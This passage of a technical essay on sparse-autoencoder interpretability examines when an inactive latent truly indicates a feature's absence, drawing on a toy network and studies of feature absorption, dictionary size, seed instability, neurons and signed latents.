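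The pattern was similar in other Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral-7B, almost all of the lost latents were negative, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern. Some of these differences may come from the SAEs. The Mistral SAEs use a ReLU, so a latent that is off can't have a positive pre-activation and counts as near zero only if its pre-activation is between −0.1 and 0. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, so a latent can be off with a pre-activation well above 0.1, which is neither negative nor near zero. TopK also forces some latents off whenever others come on. Because of these differences, using the same definition of "near zero" doesn't allow a fair comparison between models.

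Bolik and colleagues conclude that the latents are removed at the noun, not suppressed by a negative component. That contrast may be too sharp. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a pre-activation that has fallen since an earlier layer must have been lowered by a vector that some component added. This is a kind of inhibition, even if the fall stops at about zero. We can't tell from the final value whether the pre-activation fell a long way or only from just above the threshold to just below it.

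### What gets through below the threshold

Suppose a name is slightly familiar, with k = 0.3, and an SAE has a latent that matches k exactly but has a threshold of 0.5, so the latent is off. D would be 1 without inhibition, but it depends on the network's own k and not on the SAE's latent, so it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Someone who sees only the SAE's output will predict too strong a push towards declining.

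With these numbers, D changes only while the latent is off, because D stays at 0 once k reaches 0.5. We can therefore infer that D is exactly 0 if the latent is on, but only that D is between 0 and 1 if it is off.

The missing 0.3 ends up in the SAE's reconstruction error. If we replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, k becomes 0 and D rises from 0.4 to 1. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear transformation of the activation can predict a large fraction of the error vector in real networks, and a projection of the activation can accurately predict the error's size, so the error is not just noise. We can't tell from this how much of the error consists of features just below their thresholds, because it may also contain features that the dictionary lacks. But we can't assume that whatever the SAE leaves out is irrelevant, especially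 since GPT-4 predicted text much worse when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

Small values are weaker evidence about the input than large ones. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that transformers concentrate reliable evidence for a concept in the highest activations. If so, a pre-activation of 0.3 might come from a faintly familiar name or from interference, and a researcher who wants to know what is in the text has good reason to ignore it. But the value still enters D's equation, which treats 0.3 from interference exactly like 0.3 from familiarity. A threshold that is sensible for detecting concepts can therefore be wrong for explaining outputs.

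An SAE can also spread its information about a concept across several latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looks for latents that are active on every example of a concept, and points out that an SAE may have information about the concept even if no such latent exists. Different latents may be active on different examples, in which case each will be off on many examples of the concept.

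### Whether the network has a line of its own

D's threshold, at k = 0.5, doesn't depend on any SAE. A second unit, E = max(0, 1 − 4k), would stop responding at k = 0.25. At k = 0.3, further familiarity still changes D but not E. These thresholds belong to the network, but they differ between units, so none of them is *the* point at which familiarity begins.

In large networks, crossing such a threshold may usually make little difference. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changes the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's and measures how the output changes. The output hardly changes within large *stable regions* but changes sharply at their boundaries. There was typically only one boundary between two prompts, although hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign along the same path. Networks with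 random weights had no stable regions, so the regions must result from training. Their boundaries are a better candidate than any single unit's threshold for a dividing line set by the network itself.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether this resistance to small changes is related to features. In six models, they turned an early activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. Small turns had little effect, a pattern they call an *activation plateau*. They then compared turns towards candidate feature directions with turns towards mixtures of two such directions. A candidate direction might be the average difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

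Let s and t be the parts of a mixed change along the two directions, each as a fraction of the change that would break the plateau on its own. The mixture breaks the plateau when

sᵖ + tᵖ = 1

If only the total size of a change matters, p is 2. If the network is especially sensitive to the two directions, p is above 2, and a mixture of them has to be larger than a change along either one alone to have the same effect. For a direction related to wealth and one related to gender, p was 2.40 in Gemma-2-9B, so an even mixture had to be about 6% larger. Across models, p averaged about 2.3 for directions of this kind. It was closer to 2, but still above it, for the directions of SAE latents, and about 2 for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that some directions have a special role in the network's computation, not only in how researchers describe it.

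It is less helpful for deciding when a feature is on. A plateau surrounds whatever activation the input produced. If k is 0.3, a plateau would show how far k can move from 0.3 before later parts of the network change much, not how far 0.3 is from absence. The researchers also have to decide when a plateau counts as broken. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set the threshold for each pair at half of the smaller of the two largest responses, after a single threshold for all directions didn't work. They got similar values of p with thresholds from half to double that level, but the choice of threshold still affects the angle at which the plateau breaks.

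Finlayson and colleagues come closer to finding a boundary between states. They moved activations along a circle through two ordinary activation vectors and measured how much each small step changed the output of a block of layers. The output changed little near each activation and much more between them, as if each lay in its own basin. Pairs of artificial vectors usually shared a basin. They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. When they set an intervention's strength so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than with a fixed strength.

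A ridge of this sort doesn't depend on an SAE's threshold. But English seems to take up much of the space, and the other languages share the rest. An activation that leaves the Chinese basin therefore seems to enter another language's basin, not an empty region where Chinese is missing. We could call the state on the far side "Chinese is off" or "English is on", and the ridge gives us no reason to prefer either description.

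### A slightly familiar name, on each view

The three views of absence differ on the case where k is 0.3 and the latent is off. On the view that absence lies in the description, we can measure k from 0 or from 0.2, just as we could replace familiarity with unfamiliarity, as long as we change the equation for D to match. A threshold is different, because "off" covers every value of k up to 0.5, so we can't recover k from it. Someone who holds this view can say that the network's push towards declining was 0.4 because k was 0.3, but can't treat "because the latent was off" as a restatement of that explanation.

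If absence is a fact about inhibition, we need neither an SAE nor a threshold. Unit D encodes the absence of familiarity whether k starts at 0, 0.2 or 0.3, although raising k to 1 lowers D by 1, 0.6 or 0.4 respectively. If k starts at 0.5 or above, raising it doesn't lower D at all, so D doesn't encode an absence in those contexts. On this view, a list of inactive latents is poor evidence about encoded absences. Most of the latents that went off at "yellow shovel" were near zero, and to find an encoded absence we would need a later unit whose activation falls when we turn them back on.

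If absence is relative to a causal model, we have to choose both the model's variables and their defaults. A model that replaces k with a variable for whether the latent is on has no correct equation for D, because D can take any value from 0 to 1 while the latent is off. This is a reason to reject that variable outright. Choosing a default for k is harder. Suppose k = 0.3, which makes D 0.4. If the default is 0, the familiarity present lowered D from 1 to 0.4. If the default is 0.2, the same familiarity lowered D from 0.6 to 0.4. But if the network should have recognised the name, the default is 1, and the shortfall in familiarity raised D from 0 to 0.4.

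## How the choice of dictionary changes what is absent

After we fix a zero point and a threshold, we still have to choose the directions along which to measure. In the small network, we assumed that the directions for k and m were the right ones. If another set of directions describes the network equally well, a feature that is absent in one description may have no counterpart in the other.

### An absence that becomes a cancellation

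Suppose k, the amount of "familiar name", is 0 and m, the amount of an unrelated feature, is 1. We can describe the same activation vector with two coordinates at 45 degrees to the original ones:

u = (k + m)/√2

v = (k − m)/√2

Now u = 0.71 and v = −0.71, so neither is absent (though what a negative amount means is a separate question). Since k = (u + v)/√2, the equation D = max(0, 1 − 2k) becomes

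D = max(0, 1 − √2u − √2v)

In this equation u contributes −1 and v contributes +1, so D is still 1. In terms of k, the network declines because nothing inhibits D, but in terms of u and v, the same network declines because an inhibiting input and an exciting input cancel.

This rotation goes further than replacing k with n = 1 − k, because each value of k corresponded to exactly one value of n. Here k = 0 corresponds to every case in which u and v are equal and opposite, so we can't tell from u or v alone whether the name is familiar. The rotation also changes which variables count as causes. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, k = 0 is an actual cause of D = 1 and m = 1 is not. With the new variables, u = 0.71 and v = −0.71 are both actual causes, since D falls to 0 if we raise either u to 1.41 or v to 0 and hold the other fixed.

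One reason to prefer k and m is that they give a sparser description. Suppose each is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. An average of 0.2 original coordinates are non-zero per input, compared with 0.37 rotated coordinates. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to find dictionaries that give sparse descriptions. This preference isn't arbitrary, because a description's sparsity depends on the network's activations. But the sparsest description may not match what the network represents.

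### Off where the concept is plainly present

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows how sparsity can lead an SAE to leave a latent off even when the feature it represents is present. This can happen when features form a hierarchy, so that one implies another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. An SAE could represent the word with two active latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But it can use one fewer by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The paper calls this *feature absorption*.

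Their proof uses two directions at right angles, f₁ for the general feature and f₂ for the specific one, each with amount 1 when present. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures the absorption. The general latent reads the activation along f₁ − δf₂, and the specific latent writes f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the general latent has the value 1 − δ, the specific one has the value 1, and the reconstruction is

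(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exactly right for every δ. The average activity of the two latents, which training penalises, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. If these are 5% and 20%, the average activity falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore favours absorption, and it costs nothing in accuracy. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, the general latent did turn off whenever the specific feature was present. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them.

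In the small network, we could add a coordinate for "Michael Jordan" and train an SAE whose "Michael Jordan" latent absorbs familiarity. Jordan's name would turn on that latent and leave the "familiar name" latent off. The reconstruction would still have k = 1, so D would be 0 and the network would answer. But someone who saw only the list of active latents might conclude that familiarity played no part.

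The real example comes from Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers prompted to name the first letter of a word. As an independent check, they trained a *linear probe* for each letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter along one direction of the activation vector. In one SAE, latent 6510 was on for most tokens that start with S but off for "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was on instead. Its direction had a *cosine similarity* of 0.12 with the S probe's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). This was about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

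Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085. So the model was using the "starts with S" component on a word for which the "starts with S" latent was off. This is good evidence that the "starts with S" latent's zero was a false absence, because it comes from an intervention as well as the probe.

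Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for tokens whose first letter the probe got right while all of the SAE's main latents for that letter were off. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and had a clearly larger effect on the answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active at a time. The measure probably understates absorption, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. It also can't detect absorption in the model's later layers, where attention has already moved the information about the letter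 to another position.

Not every surprising zero comes from absorption, though, as the "yellow shovel" experiments suggest.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but small dictionaries leave things out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two trained on Gemma-2-2B.

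*Stitching* is a method that inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher where the "make sure" latent was active than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. A researcher with the smaller dictionary couldn't report that "make sure" was absent, because she would have no latent for it.

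Larger dictionaries also divide the same information differently. The simplest case is *feature splitting*, where one general latent becomes several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L. One of the two will be off on nearly every word that starts with L, but neither misses anything it should detect.

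Latents can also combine. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would turn on two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would turn on only one. The second description is sparser, so training may produce it. The absence of red is one latent at zero in the first dictionary and three in the second (red circle, red square and red triangle), which has no latent for red alone. We can work out from either dictionary that nothing is red, but they differ in how many things are absent and what those things are.

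To test whether real latents combine in this way, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. This *meta-SAE* described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may not fully account for the original latents. But its latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined features that the smaller one kept separate.

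Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that canonical units exist. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. That advice is sensible for steering a model, but when a researcher wants to know whether an absence caused an output, it makes the list of candidate causes depend on the task she had in mind.

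### When the encoder misses a latent

An SAE can also leave a latent off even when the best description in its own dictionary would use it. The *best sparse code* of an activation vector in a given dictionary is the one that reconstructs the vector accurately with the fewest latents. Finding this code can require searching through many combinations of latents, but the SAE's encoder doesn't search. It computes each pre-activation as a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant.

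Suppose that "blue" lies along one coordinate and "square" along another, and that a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", the last pointing halfway between the other two. The best code uses only "blue" for the vector (2, 0), only "square" for (0, 2), and only "blue square" for (1, 1). But (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two vectors, so the pre-activation of "blue square" there is the average of its pre-activations at (2, 0) and (0, 2). If both are below the threshold, so is their average. Whatever its weights, an encoder that correctly leaves "blue square" off for (2, 0) and (0, 2) must therefore also leave it off for (1, 1), where it should be on.

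This applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, which treat each latent separately. A TopK encoder compares latents, so with K = 1 it can encode all three vectors correctly. With K = 2 it turns on a second latent for the blue square, although one is enough.

This example shows that an encoder can fail, but not that trained SAEs often do. To measure how often they do, researchers could keep a trained dictionary, replace its encoder with a slow search that uses the same number of latents, and count how many zeros change. Any change would be due to the encoder's shortcut, since the network and the dictionary would be the same.

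### The same training with a different random start

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different dictionaries. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared just 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

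In a larger comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity with some latent there was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. Differences in model, dictionary size and matching rule may all help explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement.

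Agreement also depends on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The ReLU SAEs agreed with one another the most but reconstructed the activations least accurately, so the dictionaries that agree most aren't necessarily the most faithful to the network. More training didn't remove the disagreement. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

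The unstable latents seem to matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the unstable latents still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also referred more often to surface details such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. So if an explanation relies on an unstable latent being off, there is some reason to doubt that switching it on would have changed much.

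However, the unstable latents had some structure. In each SAE, they lay mostly within a limited set of dimensions, and these dimensions were similar from one seed to the next. To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane but divided it up differently, so features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

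The rotation of the small network works the same way. Two SAEs might find the same plane, with one learning k and m and the other u and v. If k = 0 and m = 1, a feature is absent only in the first SAE. But if k and m are both 0, so are u, v and every other coordinate in the plane. The whole plane can therefore be empty in both dictionaries even though they divide it differently. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

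### Neurons, where the architecture picks the directions

Some parts of a network do have directions that don't have to be learned from data. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own coordinates special. Take two neurons with pre-activations 1 and −1. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by the same formulas as before, we get u = 0 and v = 1.41. A ReLU leaves both unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We therefore can't rotate the coordinates before the ReLU without changing what the network computes. Researchers call such coordinates a *privileged basis*.

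Until recently, the evidence suggested that neurons were a poor choice for explanations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the components a model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They replaced everything outside a chosen set of components with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 components based on SAEs accounted for most of the performance, while about 50,000 neurons were needed to account for half. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the figures were 100 SAE-based components and 1,500 neurons. However, these "neurons" were coordinates at various places in the model, not necessarily places where it applies a nonlinear function.

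Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP block's last step combines its neurons' activations using a matrix of weights, and the earlier comparison used the combined outputs. On the same grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about one-hundredth as many units when they used the activations from before this step. After they switched to a better way to estimate each neuron's importance as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's performance almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. This was about as good as the best results with SAEs.

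They also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' "Dallas" experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

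So neurons are a serious alternative to learned dictionaries, and their activations don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. But an inactive neuron doesn't mean that a concept is absent, since neurons and concepts often don't match one to one. The labels in the Dallas experiment were also quite loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". If the "un" neuron were inactive, it would be misleading to report that "Austin" was absent.

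### The residual stream, and what training may add

The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis. Components read from the stream and write to it through tables of weights. If we rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust every table to match, each component receives the same numbers and the model gives the same outputs. We did this to the small network when we replaced the weight of −2 on k with weights of −√2 on u and v. Models like Llama also divide the stream by a measure of its size before components read it. This doesn't single out any coordinates, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and we can merge any scaling of individual coordinates into the next table of weights.

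Training may still make some directions special. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts each weight according to that weight's own recent history, so its updates depend on the coordinates. This could favour individual coordinates of the stream, though we have no reason to expect them to match concepts. Training also determines which directions the components read. Unit D reads the stream along the direction of k, even when we describe that direction as an equal mixture of u and v. The activation plateaus that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found suggest that real networks are slightly more sensitive to certain directions than to mixtures of them.

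When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though the architecture and SAE settings were the same. So the stable latents in the ordinary GPT-2 must reflect something it learned in training, not just the SAE's training method. Automatic descriptions couldn't reliably reveal this difference, because latents from the random network could also score highly on a standard test of how well a description predicts a latent's activity.

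### Whether agreement shows that an absence is real

If many dictionaries contain a latent with nearly the same direction, that is good evidence that the direction reflects something about the trained network. It is much weaker evidence that the feature is absent whenever the latent is off, partly because the dictionaries might all make the same mistake. The proof about absorption applies regardless of the seed, so a hundred SAEs could all leave the "starts with S" latent off for the word "short" because they share the same penalty.

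The matching rule is also quite permissive. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, the angle between k and u. By this rule, every direction in the dictionary with k and m has a match in the one with u and v, even though familiarity is absent in one description and cancelled out in the other. However, 0.7 is a high similarity in GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Even the best match among 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. Leask and colleagues also found that, above a similarity of 0.5, the similarity between two latents' directions was a good predictor of the similarity between their activations. But this is a general tendency, whereas an explanation that cites an absence depends on what a latent did on one particular input.

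Counting how often two latents are off together doesn't help either. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and two unrelated latents that were each active that often would both be off on about 99% of tokens. A fairer test would look only at inputs where there is some reason to expect the feature, such as words that start with S, and check whether the latents are off on the same ones.

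Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are likely to make different mistakes. A linear probe has no sparsity penalty to encourage absorption, which is why it could expose the false absence at "short". Neurons don't depend on a learned dictionary. Suppose the "familiar name" latent is off for Michael Batkin in several SAEs, and a probe also detects no familiarity. Suppose also that removing the probe's direction from the activation doesn't change the reply, while adding it makes the network answer. We would then have a strong case that familiarity really was absent and that its absence made a difference. If the latent was off in all the SAEs but the probe detected familiarity, we should suspect absorption and look for a more specific latent that is on, perhaps one for people called Michael.

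## Whether a negative projection is an absence or an opposite

When we rotated the small network's coordinates, one of the new coordinates was −0.71. A negative projection like this could mean that the opposite of a feature is present, as a negative bank balance means a debt, or that the feature is absent, as when an empty kitchen scale shows −2 grams. It could also mean that the network stores an unrelated feature in the opposite direction. Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) output zero in all three cases, so we can't tell from a zero which case it is.

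### How a negative value becomes zero

One might think that an SAE has to discard negative values to keep the number of active latents small. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that these are separate requirements. They treat the encoder as the first step in a search for a good sparse description. For a latent with pre-activation u, this step looks for the value z with the lowest cost, where the cost is

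½(z − u)², plus λ if z is not zero

Suppose u is −2 and λ is 0.5. Setting z to 0 gives a loss of 2, while setting it to −2 gives a loss of only 0.5. If the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, the best value is therefore −2. The best value is 0 only if we also forbid negative values, and with that rule added, the solution is exactly a JumpReLU. Zhu and colleagues derive the ReLU and TopK designs in the same way, from other measures of sparsity and the same rule. In a TopK SAE, the ranking usually enforces the rule, because a pre-activation of −7 ranks below one of 0.01.

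Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, says that requiring latents to be non-negative is common but not essential, and explains the requirement by the idea that each component should contribute in only one direction. This builds into the SAE the assumption that features come in amounts from zero upwards. If such an SAE outputs zero for a latent whose pre-activation is −7, we still don't know whether the network itself treats −7 like zero.

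### Latents with a sign

Zhu and colleagues propose dropping the rule. Their AbsTopK design keeps the K pre-activations farthest from zero, with their signs. If four latents have pre-activations of 0.9, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.1 and K is 2, TopK gives 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, but AbsTopK gives 0.9, 0, −0.8 and 0.

The argument for AbsTopK is that many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and an SAE without negative values must use two latents for such a concept or lose one of its ends. In an illustration using pairs of sentences that differed only in having "man" or "woman" at one point, a single AbsTopK latent was positive at "man" and negative at "woman". A ReLU latent for "man" would be off at "woman" and presumably also at "table", whereas a signed latent can be negative at "woman" and off at "table". Which word gets the minus sign is arbitrary, because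 reversing a latent's direction and all its values leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. They then used latents to steer the two larger models towards safer replies. Steering at one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. AbsTopK also scored higher than TopK on both tests in the other three comparisons, though in one the difference on HarmBench was only 0.4 points.

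These results are a good reason to use signed latents, but they are weaker evidence that the network's concepts have two ends. Allowing negative values can't make the best possible reconstruction worse. A dictionary of 1,000 signed latents also covers 2,000 directions, which would help even if the two ends of each latent were unrelated.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether the positive and negative ends of a direction belong together. Each latent in their design is positive when its pre-activation is above an upper threshold, negative when it is below a lower one, and zero in the "dead zone" between them. With thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5, pre-activations of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.8 would make a latent positive, zero and negative, respectively. A negative pre-activation therefore counts as an absence only if it falls in the dead zone.

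If a fraction p of all features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as a non-negative one, so it can be as little as half the size. Wieciech and colleagues tested this at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 non-negative ones, and the shares of variance explained differed by at most 0.025. This is weaker evidence for the saving than it seems, because in at least five of the six comparisons more than half of the non-negative latents never activated.

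Between 4% and 77% of the signed latents used both signs often enough for the researchers to calibrate each sign separately, depending on the place in the model and the size of the dictionary. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two sides. One latent, for example, had "Parent Revolution" on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that the second sign mainly saves space. So we usually shouldn't read a negative value of one of these latents as the opposite of whatever makes it positive.

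They also report that adjusting a single signed latent could push the model's behaviour in either direction, whereas adjusting a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not do this. This is partly unsurprising, because small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects in any network whose output changes smoothly. Still, the contrast with the pairs suggests that the two sides of a signed latent can have linked effects even when we have no names for them.

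### Negative numbers that describe a change

Negative numbers also appear when researchers describe a change to a network's state. Researchers add a *steering vector* to a model's activations to alter its behaviour. They can make one by averaging the activations for prompts that end in an answer showing the behaviour, then subtracting the average for prompts that end in an answer without it. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried to describe such vectors in terms of latents. Their main example was *corrigibility*, a model's willingness to let people correct it, in the version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions.

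Feeding the corrigibility vector straight into an SAE doesn't work. Its strongest latent, number 4888, had a value of 95.04, but the same latent had a value of 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Ordinary activations have large negative projections onto this latent's direction, so the encoder adds a constant of 86.20 to bring the usual pre-activation close to zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the usual negative part, but the encoder still adds the constant. A negative projection measured from the origin is therefore the normal state along this direction, rather than an absence or an opposite.

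Mayne and colleagues therefore ran the SAE on both groups of prompts and compared each latent's average values. For each of the seven behaviours they looked at, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. So about half of a steering vector's largest components seem to be negative, and an SAE whose latents can't go below zero can't express them.

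This finding is evidence that steering vectors remove some features while adding others, and that standard SAEs can't describe the removals, but it doesn't show that any feature has a negative amount. If a latent's value is 2 without the behaviour and 0.5 with it, the difference is −1.5 although both values are positive. Swapping the two groups of prompts would also reverse every sign, leaving 56 negative latents instead of 44. We should expect a split near half if the behaviour and its alternative each involve a similar number of features.

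An SAE's output can even make a removal look like an addition. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the prompts without corrigibility, while latent 3517 was rarely active on either group of prompts. Their directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Given the steering vector, the SAE set latent 14004 to zero and turned latent 3517 on. Someone reading this output would think that the vector adds whatever latent 3517 stands for, but a more natural interpretation is that it removes what latent 14004 stands for.

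The right interpretation may depend on the starting activation. Suppose two features lie at opposite ends of one line, and a steering vector adds 1 to the position on that line. If the position was −2, it moves to −1, and the feature at the negative end weakens. If it was 0, it moves to 1, and the feature at the positive end appears. If it was −0.5, it moves to 0.5, so the first feature disappears and the second appears. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later work to test whether the model behaves differently in these cases.

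### Unrelated features on one line

Zhu and colleagues support the idea of two-ended concepts with a well-known result about word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen", so moving in one direction leads from male words to female ones. But the result doesn't show where zero lies along that direction. The step from "man" to "woman" could add a female feature, remove a male one, or do both.

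Superposition gives a more general reason to doubt that opposite directions mean opposite concepts. In the toy models of superposition, as Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, recounts, two features that compete for a single dimension end up pointing in opposite directions. The features are independent of each other, so neither is in any sense the opposite of the other. Suppose their amounts are a and b, and the network stores only the number

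h = a − b

It can then recover a as max(0, h) and b as max(0, −h).

| a | b | h | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works except when both features are present, because then they cancel out. If each is present on 5% of inputs, both are present on only 0.25%, so the network represents two features in one dimension and rarely makes a mistake.

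Let a be "familiar name" and b be "text in French". When h is −1, the text is in French and contains no familiar name, but French is not the opposite of familiarity. When h is 0, either both features are absent or both are present. A negative projection is therefore a more reliable sign that there is no familiar name than a projection of exactly zero.

The number of absences that cause an output also depends on whether the causal model has one variable or two. Suppose D takes h as input instead of k, so D = max(0, 1 − 2h). If a is 0 and b is 1, then h is −1 and D is 3. In a causal model whose only variable is h, the actual cause of D = 3 is h = −1. If the model has separate variables for a and b, there are two actual causes, a = 0 and b = 1, since changing either one reduces D to 1. The absence of a familiar name (a = 0) is therefore a cause only in the second model, because the first has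 no variable for it.

One way to tell real opposites from features that merely share a line is to ask whether both can apply at once. Wieciech and colleagues give the example of pressure, which can be too high or too low but not both. A network therefore loses nothing by using one number for the two. But a French text can contain a familiar name, and a network that stores "text in French" and "familiar name" on one line should do unusually badly on such texts. Researchers could look for mistakes like this wherever they suspect that two features share a line.

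### What pairs of opposite latents are evidence of

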